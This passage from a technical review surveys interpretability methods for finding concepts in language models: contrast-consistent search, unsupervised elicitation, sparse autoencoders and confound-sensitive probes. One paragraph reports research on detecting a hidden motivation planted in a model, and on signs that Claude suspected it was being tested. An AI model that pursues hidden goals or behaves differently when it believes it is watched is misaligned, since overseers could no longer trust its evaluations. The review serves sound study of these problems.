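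These experiments show that a search with contrast pairs can find another feature instead of truth, or here sentiment, when the two vary independently. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary texts, because the researchers chose conspicuous features for the test.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to remove a competing feature without having to name it. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels most of what distinguishes "Yes" from "No" and true from false, and leaves what the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". They cluster these averages with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Within each cluster, they then centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, and run CCS or principal component analysis as before.

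A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that, along one direction, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations starts at 3 for "Banana" pairs and −3 for "Shed" pairs, and is 1 higher if the right answer is "yes" and 1 lower if it is "no". The possible differences are 4, 2, −2 and −4, so the sign shows which word was added. If all four are equally common, the overall mean is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting each cluster's own mean, 3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed", leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the sign now shows the right answer.

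Laurito and colleagues used Mistral-7B to repeat the experiments with added words and with Alice's opinion. The table shows the percentage of reviews whose sentiment each method identified correctly.

| Added feature | Method | Whole-set normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
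| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but accuracy remained clearly below that of the labelled probe. The results with Alice are harder to interpret because only a few CCS probes on Mistral had learned her opinion, so most of the poor ones must have failed in some other way. Her opinion did interfere with probes on other models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues also repeated the experiment about companies on three models but could not reproduce the original result.

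Cluster normalisation can't help when the prompt changes which answers the model represents as true. On a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions, CCS was 66 percent accurate with a plain prompt and 76 percent accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the accuracies were 65 and 76 percent. There was no distracting feature to remove, and the method can't separate the model's knowledge from its predictions of what a character would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, because representing the beliefs of many kinds of people is useful for predicting internet text, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

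Subtracting the cluster mean also can't separate truth from a competing feature that is correlated with the right answer. In the example above, if "yes" were correct for every "Banana" pair, all of those differences would be 4, and subtracting the cluster mean would remove truth along with the word. The experiments avoided this by adding the words and opinions at random, but a topic confound is correlated with the right answer.

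### Searching through the model's outputs

Later work on the same problem is called unsupervised elicitation, and some of it no longer uses activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses only the model's outputs. ICM searches for a set of labels, such as "True" and "False", that the model can easily predict from one another, without training a probe.

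For each example xᵢ with a proposed label yᵢ, the researcher puts the other labelled examples in the prompt and records the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labels, P. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled "True". The search looks for labels that maximise U = αP − I, where α sets the balance between P and I.

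Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, another says the reverse, and a similar pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. To be consistent, each pair needs one "True" and one "False". Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels favour honesty and correct code. Then P = 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. Labels that favour honesty and cheating are equally consistent, but the model might give each a probability of only 0.5, so that P = 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77. Reversing all the labels would keep the pattern, but the model would give the reversed set a lower probability because it has already learned what "True", "False" and "harmless" mean, whereas CCS has no such information for settling the sign.

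ICM can't try every possible set of labels because there are far too many. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. If U rises, it keeps the change. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it can escape from early mistakes, but the probability of doing so shrinks as the search goes on.

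Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9 percent, compared with 92.0 percent after training on the correct labels and 63.0 percent for CCS. On school mathematics, the figures were 77.0, 78.1 and 67.0 percent, respectively. The comparison with CCS is somewhat uneven because CCS uses a linear probe rather than a retrained model.

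ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The word "sun" is easy to detect, but it has little to do with how the model judges poems.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features satisfy simple consistency. It rules out some of these features, but labels that track a topic or a character's opinion can also be easy to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and several related methods as ways of maximising coherence, which it defines as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. On this account, ICM favours the true labels only if they are the most probable ones under the pretrained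 model. ICM also produces labels rather than a direction, so a researcher who wants to locate the concept in the activations still has to train a probe on those labels, and the probe will learn whatever they track.

### Tests with a feature more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both kinds of method on texts with a strong competing feature. They replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. In this method, a model labels examples over several rounds, with its labels from the previous round in the prompt. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested CCS, principal components and several other methods, all on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from 2024.

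In one test the model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more prominent. The model may also have treated it as evidence, which would be reasonable if it couldn't tell that the answer had been chosen at random. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or principal components in this test.

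Two other tests used features already present in the texts. The first used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method, including bootstrapped prompting, gave answers that matched the statement's leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. Prominence may not be the only reason for this result, since a small model may find leaning easier to judge than accuracy. The second test used online comments, and the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Most methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, but bootstrapped prompting matched explicitness better.

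These tests still used labels in small ways. Canavan and colleagues trained the probes on the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems, and chose the sign of each unsupervised probe by its score against the correct answers. Someone working without labels could not make either choice this way.

Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the training solutions were correct. CCS and principal components did much worse when all of them were correct, as expected. Every text that affirms a solution is then true and every text that denies one is false, so subtracting the two group means should remove truth together with the answer word. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but the methods then did as well as on balanced data or better, which the researchers call surprising.

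In another experiment, they used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed mathematics solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the opinions. CCS instead separated the solutions from the opinions.

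## Sparse autoencoders and tests with a known answer

Contrast-consistent search looks for one direction that satisfies one rule, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for thousands of directions at once, on the assumption that a few of them are enough to describe any one activation. It is hard to check on ordinary text whether these directions are the model's own concepts, because nobody has a full list of those concepts. Some researchers have therefore tested SAEs on data they generated themselves, where they know which directions the SAE should find.

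### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The columns of D form the dictionary, with one direction in activation space for each feature. Training starts from random values of W, b, D and c, and adjusts them to minimise this loss, averaged over many tokens:

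L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active feature and is weighted by λ. The columns of D normally have a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The top-k variant drops the penalty, and its encoder instead keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.

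Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first of which rises with grief and the second with funerals. The dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for grief, (0, 1) for funerals and (0.6, 0.8) for grief at a funeral. The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with the first two directions and 0.5 with the third. A top-k encoder with k = 1 that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets 3, 4 and 5, so it keeps only the third direction.

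The loss is therefore lower when a single feature represents a common combination, even if the model has a separate direction for each part. In this example the dictionary also has a direction for grief alone, which would rebuild the activation (2, 0) exactly. But if grief rarely occurred without a funeral in the training texts, that direction would do little to lower the loss, and the SAE might never learn it.

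Training a sparse autoencoder uses no labels, but people usually need labels to find and name the features they want. Templeton and colleagues, for example, searched for features using prompts about a concept. The tests below also use known concepts to select which feature to score.

### Split features and repeated training

SAEs often spread one concept over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. An SAE might represent grief with one feature for the death of a parent, another for the end of a marriage and a third for the phrases of condolence letters, none of which matches the label "grief" very well. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric explanation. Suppose the activations lie on a curved m-dimensional surface and the SAE can use at most m features per token. The paper proves that an SAE with low reconstruction error must then switch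 between different sets of features even for activations that lie close together. Each set fits only one patch of the surface, much like a flat tile on a globe.

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting values can also produce different dictionaries. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained each of their SAEs from three random starts, and the share of variance explained barely changed. This is limited evidence of stability, because two dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well using different directions. A direct comparison has to match each feature in one dictionary with the closest direction in the other, since the order of the features is arbitrary. A feature that appears in every run is unlikely to be an accident of the starting values, but it could still be a topic feature, because every run could learn topic from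 the data.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers often judge SAE features by how easy they are to explain. In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts on which a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The feature gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open research models of many sizes, after randomising the models' weights in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models.

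Even an untrained network's activations carry information about which words it received, so a sparse autoencoder trained on them can find a feature that is active whenever the word "coffin" appears. Features that only follow wording can get high interpretability scores because they are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random baseline and measure how abstract the features are.

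Tests with labels are better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs trained on the real Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a random copy. The SAEs from the real model scored clearly higher on most measures that use labels, especially sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few features, and a test of whether switching off features removes an unwanted correlation. They scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability. The SAEs from the random copy scored higher on one measure, which tests whether switching off the features for one concept harms only the probe for that concept. *SAEBench* cautions against reading much into this result, because probes on a random network have less accuracy to lose.

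### Why the data alone can't settle the question

Hidden factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them, apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and scale. They are generally not identifiable without further assumptions.

Suppose every activation is a function of two independent hidden factors, g for grief and t for topic, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let u = (g + t)/√2 and v = (g − t)/√2. These are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance, and we can calculate g and t from them, so the same activations are also a function of u and v. Each of u and v mixes grief with topic, but an analyst who has only the activations can't tell which pair is the real one. More data doesn't help, because both pairs give the activations the same distribution.

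The same problem arises with other distributions. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who proved that an analyst can't recover independent factors from data alone if the function that turns them into data is unrestricted. The idea of the proof is to stretch each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotate the factors as above, and then reverse the stretching. The new factors are still independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, but each mixes several old ones.

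Extra assumptions can rule out these alternatives. If the factors are not normally distributed and the activations are a linear mixture of them, independent component analysis can recover the factors, but not their order or scale. Mueller and colleagues list other things that can help, such as pairs of texts that differ in only a few factors, texts from several settings in which the factors behave differently, changes over time, and limits on the function that produces the data.

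SAEs depend on sparsity. If only one of two factors is usually active at a time, the activations fall along two lines, and the directions of those lines give the sparsest description. With rotated directions, nearly every activation would need two active features. But this works only if each factor often occurs without the other. If grief and funerals nearly always occur together, most of the activations fall along the line between them, and the sparsest description is the combined feature from the earlier example.

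Under a weaker kind of identifiability, the method recovers the factors only up to an invertible matrix, so every recovered feature may be a mixture of all the factors. A linear probe trained with labels can undo the mixing, so the factors are still just as decodable, but no single feature can be called a concept.

### Concepts as log-probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, asked what next-token training itself implies about hidden concepts. In their theory, hidden concepts c produce both a text x and its next token y, so the true probability of the next token is a sum over all possible combinations of concept values:

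p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

A language model calculates this probability in another way. It takes the dot product of the last layer's activation h with a fixed vector g(y) for each token, and p(y|x) is proportional to exp(h·g(y)). Perfect training would make the two expressions equal. The team takes logarithms of both and subtracts the equation for a reference token y₀, which cancels the normalising constant and leaves h·(g(y) − g(y₀)) on one side. With enough different tokens, these equations determine h. Under some further conditions, the solution is approximately

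h ≈ A log p(c|x) + b

where log p(c|x) is a list of the log-probabilities of the possible combinations, and A is an unknown matrix that mixes them.

This gives a meaning to an activation's position along a concept's direction. For a yes-no concept, the position depends on the log-odds that the concept applies. The log-odds are 0 when the text leaves the concept equally likely to be true or false, 2.2 when the probability is 90 percent, and 4.6 when it is 99 percent. An activation therefore lies further along the direction when the text is stronger evidence for the concept.

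It also means that the theory doesn't guarantee a grief direction unaffected by funerals. In ordinary writing, a coffin makes grief more likely, so log p(grief|x) rises when the text mentions one. Even a feature that recovered this quantity perfectly would still respond to topic.

The further conditions are fairly demanding, since the text must nearly determine the concepts, while the choice of any one next token must reveal little about them. The result also covers only the last layer of an ideally trained model. To test it on real models, Liu and colleagues used 27 pairs of texts from an earlier study, with each pair differing in one yes-no concept. They calculated the difference between the activations in each pair and trained a classifier for each concept. In several model families, including Llama-2 and Pythia, each classifier's weights aligned much more closely with the difference for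 its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. The theory predicts this, but so would most other explanations of why concepts have directions.

They then used the classifiers to evaluate four kinds of SAE, taking the best-matching feature for each concept. The average correlation between these features and the classifiers was below 0.8 for every kind of SAE.

### Concept Component Analysis

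In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into ConCA, a label-free method intended to undo the mixing and recover each concept's log-probability. Many combinations of a matrix and a set of log-probabilities would produce the same activations. To choose between them, ConCA assumes that only a few concepts are present in any text.

An ordinary SAE would misapply this assumption because it pushes feature values towards zero to make features inactive, whereas a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. A concept with a probability of 1 percent has a log-probability of −4.6. ConCA therefore penalises the probabilities, or a smooth approximation to them, instead of their logarithms. Its encoder is linear except for a normalisation step meant to reduce overfitting.

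The team trained ConCA on 200 million tokens of text and tested it with the same 27 pairs. The better versions had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the supervised estimates, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. These estimates follow from the same theory as ConCA, so the test may favor it. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of eight further tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts.

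Another result raises doubts about what sparsity contributes. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the sparsity penalty from 0.1 to 0.00005, the correlation for most versions stayed between about 0.72 and 0.74. In theory, sparsity picks out the true concepts from the many possible solutions, so the correlation should fall when the penalty almost disappears. They present the steady correlation as a sign of stability, but also acknowledge that, with real data, several sparse solutions may fit equally well and some may capture noise instead of concepts.

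### A toy model with five hidden processes

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tested label-free recovery on a model whose hidden factors were known exactly. The data came from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can track the probability of each state. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Earlier research had found that language models trained on such data arrange their activations in this triangle, a structure Levinson calls a belief geometry.

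The toy data combined five independent processes, three of this kind and two of a more general kind. Each token carried one output from every process, which made 432 possible tokens. A small transformer trained on these sequences predicted the next token correctly 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for guessing. Its activations contained all five processes, but often along shared directions. In Levinson's plots of the principal components, every view that separated the outputs of one process also separated those of at least one other.

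For the recovery, Levinson first trained a top-k SAE with 256 features. He then grouped features whose dictionary directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a shape with corners to each group's contribution to the activations. He used the true probabilities only for scoring, by testing how well a linear regression could predict them from each group on new data. Each process had its own group, and a sixth group contained only noise. The R² was 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three-state processes and 0.58 and 0.55 for the other two, with a mean of 0.61.

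The result is impressive for a method that received no labels, but the figures come from the best of many settings for the SAE, the number of groups and the layer. That choice relied on the known answer, which wouldn't normally be available. The five processes were also independent, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when hidden factors are confounded.

Levinson then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, using a public SAE with 16,384 features, about 68 of which are active on an average token. The search produced 13 groups that seemed to form a triangle or a shape with four corners. For comparison, he grouped features at random, and three of these groups passed the same screening.

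Features can appear to form a triangle just because each covers a different part of the same space. If the triangle itself matters, a token's position in it should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test near the corners or in the interior, and two of those five passed in both places. None of the three random groups passed.

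That contrast is weaker than it sounds. With five passes among 16 groups, all three random groups would fail about 29 percent of the time even if they were as likely to pass as real ones. The test also compares a position calculated from as many as 26 features with one feature at a time, so a group could pass simply because it pools information from several features. Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the strongest result.

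Steering was even less conclusive, because the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones. Only one group passed the prediction test and also had a higher steering score than every random group. It seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person, although the second-person corner was not recognisable even in unsteered text. Most of the other groups also appeared to concern grammar or register, which are real properties of language but closely tied to wording. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary.

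### When the known concepts vary together

Mueller and colleagues tested what happens when two concepts are correlated, which is the situation that matters most for the topic confound. They wrote a grammar that generates simple English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced about 383,000 training sentences, from which the team selected sets with a chosen correlation between two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several kinds of SAE, as well as probes with labels, on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the language models themselves.

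They scored the results with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept zⱼ, they found the feature f̂ⱼ whose strength correlated most with the concept on training sentences. They then measured the correlation ρ between that feature and the concept on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were unrelated, and averaged over the n concepts:

MCC = (ρ(f̂₁, z₁) + … + ρ(f̂ₙ, zₙ))/n

For concepts with more than two values, they treated each value as a separate yes-no question and averaged the results first.

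This score can expose a confound because the test sentences are balanced. Suppose positive sentiment and science have a correlation of 0.9 in the training sentences. A feature that responds only to science would then also have a correlation of 0.9 with positive sentiment, so it could be chosen as the sentiment feature. On the test sentences, its correlation with sentiment would be about 0.

Most methods, including the probes trained with labels, got worse once the training correlation rose above 0.5. For two yes-no properties that each hold in half of the texts, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree in 75 percent of them. In Klein's experiment, opinions of the food and service agreed in 90 percent of the restaurant reviews, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. In theory, a couple of sentences in which only one of two concepts is present are enough to separate them, but in practice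 the methods needed many more.

The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences, kept a stable score until the correlation reached 1 and was the best of the unsupervised methods. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team trained it on the last layer and the others on a middle layer. Probes did substantially better than any SAE, and Mueller and colleagues recommend a supervised method for researchers who already know which concept they are looking for.

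### One concept in many features

The same experiments also measured feature splitting. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a set number of features improved noticeably as that number rose to about ten, and with ordinary ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

Some of this may be due to the set-up. The grammar expresses negative sentiment through words such as "evil", "discredited" and "corrupted", and an SAE with a feature for each word would spread sentiment across those features. The ReLU SAEs were also not very sparse. On average, between 41 and 50 percent of their features were active, against less than 1 percent for the public SAEs in the comparison, which were trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The public SAEs scored about as well on MCC as the best standard SAEs trained on the grammar.

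Mueller and colleagues then used steering to test whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each concept value, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on a probe at the last layer and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Selectivity is the resulting change in the target's log-probability, divided by the sum of the changes in values of the other concepts, ignoring signs. The table shows the mean selectivity for SAEs trained on sentences in which two concepts had a low or high correlation.

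| SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.25 means that the changes in the other concepts added up to four times the change in the target. Each target has seven to nine other values that could change, so on average each of them moved roughly half as much as the target. A few features did much better, scoring above 1. Scores were low even when the concepts were almost unrelated in the training data, so correlation between concepts can't be the main cause of the low scores.

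When the team steered with two features at once, the target changed by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering with each one alone. The features therefore don't interfere with each other's effects, even though each affects several concepts.

These results have two limitations. Steering at five times the highest normal value is strong enough that it may push activations into a range where side effects are more common. The team also measured the effects with probes at the last layer instead of reading the model's output, though the probes were accurate for their own concept and at chance for the others, so they are unlikely to have created the side effects. Even so, the experiment shows that a feature can match a single concept in every test based on correlation and still change several concepts when used for steering.

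### Topic persists from one token to the next

Sentences from a grammar are too short to show another weakness of SAEs. The loss treats every token separately, although the tokens of a text share a subject, a speaker and often a mood. Lubana and colleagues make this assumption explicit by reading the loss as a statement about probability. Minimising the loss is equivalent to looking for the most probable features given the activations, if the probability of the features before seeing the data is

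P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖f₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖f_T‖₁)

Here each f is the list of feature strengths for one token, and ‖f‖₁ is their sum. The expression is a product with one factor per token, so it treats the features of one token as independent of those of the next. It also assumes that the start of a text needs about as many features as the end.

Real activations fit neither assumption. In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activation. The activations also filled steadily more dimensions as a text went on.

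To see what SAEs miss, the team split the activations for a story into a part that changes slowly from token to token and a part that changes quickly. They then scored each part's similarity to the SAE features on a scale from 0 to 1. Three kinds of SAE scored 0.54 for the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part. When the team clustered the story's tokens by their SAE features, the clusters mostly grouped identical or similar words from unrelated points in the story, such as repeated uses of "and".

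Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part it can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. It rebuilt activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 with the slow changes, and its clusters corresponded to events in the story. In 50 stories written by GPT-5 with clear breaks between events, the predictable parts were also much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events.

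An emotion that lasts for a whole story belongs to the slow part, so an ordinary SAE may split it into features for individual words. But the topic of a story lasts just as long, so a method that captures slow changes better should be better at finding both, and persistence alone can't be used to distinguish them.

### Descriptions in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of a language model receives an activation and writes a text about it. A second copy receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic trains the two together and rewards them for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Nobody has to supply a list of concepts beforehand or name the features afterwards.

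Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated investigator found the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with these descriptions, and in less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a programming benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Benchmark problems and ordinary conversations also differ in subject and format, so the difference in rates could reflect the kind of text rather than suspicion.

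The descriptions can also be false. One included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. False claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to catch than false quotations, which can be checked against the text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

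## How to tell a concept from its topic or wording

Researchers usually judge a direction by how accurately it sorts texts, whether or not they used labels to find it. But a direction can be accurate because it tracks something that accompanies the concept, rather than the concept itself. For better evidence, researchers can separate the two by changing only a text's topic or wording, or by inserting words associated with the concept into texts that lack it. They can also run several easier checks, though most of these rule out problems other than topic.

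### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein compares a pure score with a mixed one. Let T be 1 for a story of grief and 0 for a story of joy, and let N be 1 if the story takes place at a funeral and 0 otherwise. The mixed score is T + N/2.

| Story | T | N | Pure score, T | Mixed score, T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, no funeral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joy at a funeral | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grief, no funeral | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
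| Grief at a funeral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With either score, a threshold of 0.75 classifies all four kinds of story correctly. Making the four kinds equally common in the test set doesn't reveal the difference between the scores, since both are still 100 percent accurate. The difference appears only when N changes and T stays the same. Moving a story of grief from a funeral to an office leaves the pure score at 1 but lowers the mixed score from 1.5 to 1.

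Trained probes end up with mixed scores partly because real activations are noisy. Suppose the activations reveal grief only imperfectly, and grief and funerals go together in 90 percent of the training stories. Signs of a funeral then help the probe predict the label, so training gives them some weight.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein trained probes on texts in which the concept and the nuisance agreed in a chosen share of cases, ρ, which was 50, 70 or 90 percent. The study uses four main measures:

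- Decodability is the AUROC for the concept on new texts with the same ρ.
- Leakage is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same concept value. If A₀ and A₁ are the AUROCs for the nuisance when T is 0 and 1, leakage is (|A₀ − 0.5| + |A₁ − 0.5|)/2.
- The conflict score is the AUROC for the concept on only those texts in which T and N differ.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is the average change in the score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the two concept classes on balanced texts. It is positive if the score moves the way the correlation in training would suggest.

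In the example above, the pure score has no leakage and no counterfactual sensitivity. The mixed score has a leakage of 0.5, the maximum, because within each class it ranks every funeral story above the others. Its counterfactual sensitivity is also 0.5. The conflict score is 1 for both, because both rank stories of joy at a funeral below stories of grief elsewhere. The conflict score falls only if noise or a heavily weighted nuisance puts some of these stories in the wrong order.

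Crowd workers had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. For example, the model removed a negation in the Amazon reviews by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without knowing which text had been edited or what was supposed to differ. Klein kept a pair only if both models accepted it. Other edits, used as a placebo, replaced neutral words with synonyms.

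In each setting, Klein compared 70 standard probes on Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on Gemma-2-9B, built with three methods at seven layers. The last two columns of the table show the range of counterfactual sensitivity among probes whose decodability was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, at ρ = 0.9.

| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Edits accepted | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
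| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its sensitivity, most clearly in the biographies. On Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998, yet some were over four times as sensitive to gender as others. More accurate probes weren't consistently less sensitive. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between decodability and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model.

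Checking that a probe responds to its own concept does little to show whether it also responds to others. In the restaurant reviews, edits that changed only the opinion of the service moved the scores of all the most accurate probes by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, but the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

An additional test used online comments, with toxicity as the concept and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. At ρ = 0.9, the most accurate probes had conflict scores below 0.5, which means they tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

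### Where the sensitivity comes from

A simple model shows two sources of this sensitivity. Suppose each activation is h = Tu + Nv + noise, where u and v are directions of length 1 for the concept and the nuisance. The nuisance occurs in a share ρ of the texts with the concept and 1 − ρ of the texts without it. A probe that uses the difference between the class means therefore has the direction

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

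Adding only the nuisance to a text changes the score w·h by w·v. If u and v are perpendicular, this change is 2ρ − 1, and the gap between the classes on balanced texts is w·u = 1. The counterfactual sensitivity is then 0 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. In a simulation of this kind, Klein measured sensitivities of about 0 and 0.75.

The second source is overlap between the directions. With balanced training texts, w equals u, but adding the nuisance still changes the score by u·v, the cosine of the angle between u and v. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, which may be why balanced training worked less well there. On Qwen, rewriting the opinion of the food still typically moved scores up or down by 0.25, although the average signed change was only 0.07. In the other three settings, the average signed change for the most accurate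 probes was within 0.08 of zero.

Researchers who can't balance the training texts can try to remove the nuisance from the activations. Klein did this by projecting out the directions along which the nuisance varied within each concept class, then training an ordinary probe on what remained. At ρ = 0.9 on Qwen, this lowered the probe's sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.34 for restaurant reviews, from 0.22 to 0.07 for biographies, and from 0.17 to 0.07 for the use of the first person. Accuracy was statistically equivalent in the last two settings, but the accuracy estimate for restaurant reviews was too imprecise to tell. Removing these directions can therefore make a probe much less sensitive with little loss of accuracy, but it requires labels for the nuisance and leaves some sensitivity.

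Nuisance labels can also help choose among existing probes. When Klein picked the standard probe with the highest conflict score instead of the one with the highest decodability, average sensitivity for restaurant reviews on Qwen fell from 0.69 to 0.54, and AUROC fell by 0.012.

The edits are the weakest part of the study. The two judges often disagreed, and they rejected half of the restaurant edits that were correct according to human labels, though 94 percent of those they accepted were correct. Two other language models rated 12 to 22 percent of the edits in samples of the accepted negation edits as faulty, for example because the opinion or its strength had changed. Most of the faulty edits had added a negation. These errors probably don't explain the main result, because the ranking of the probes was similar whichever edits Klein included. More fundamentally, each edit tests only one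 nuisance that somebody thought of, so a service probe unaffected by the food could still respond to the prices.

### Inserting the cue without the concept

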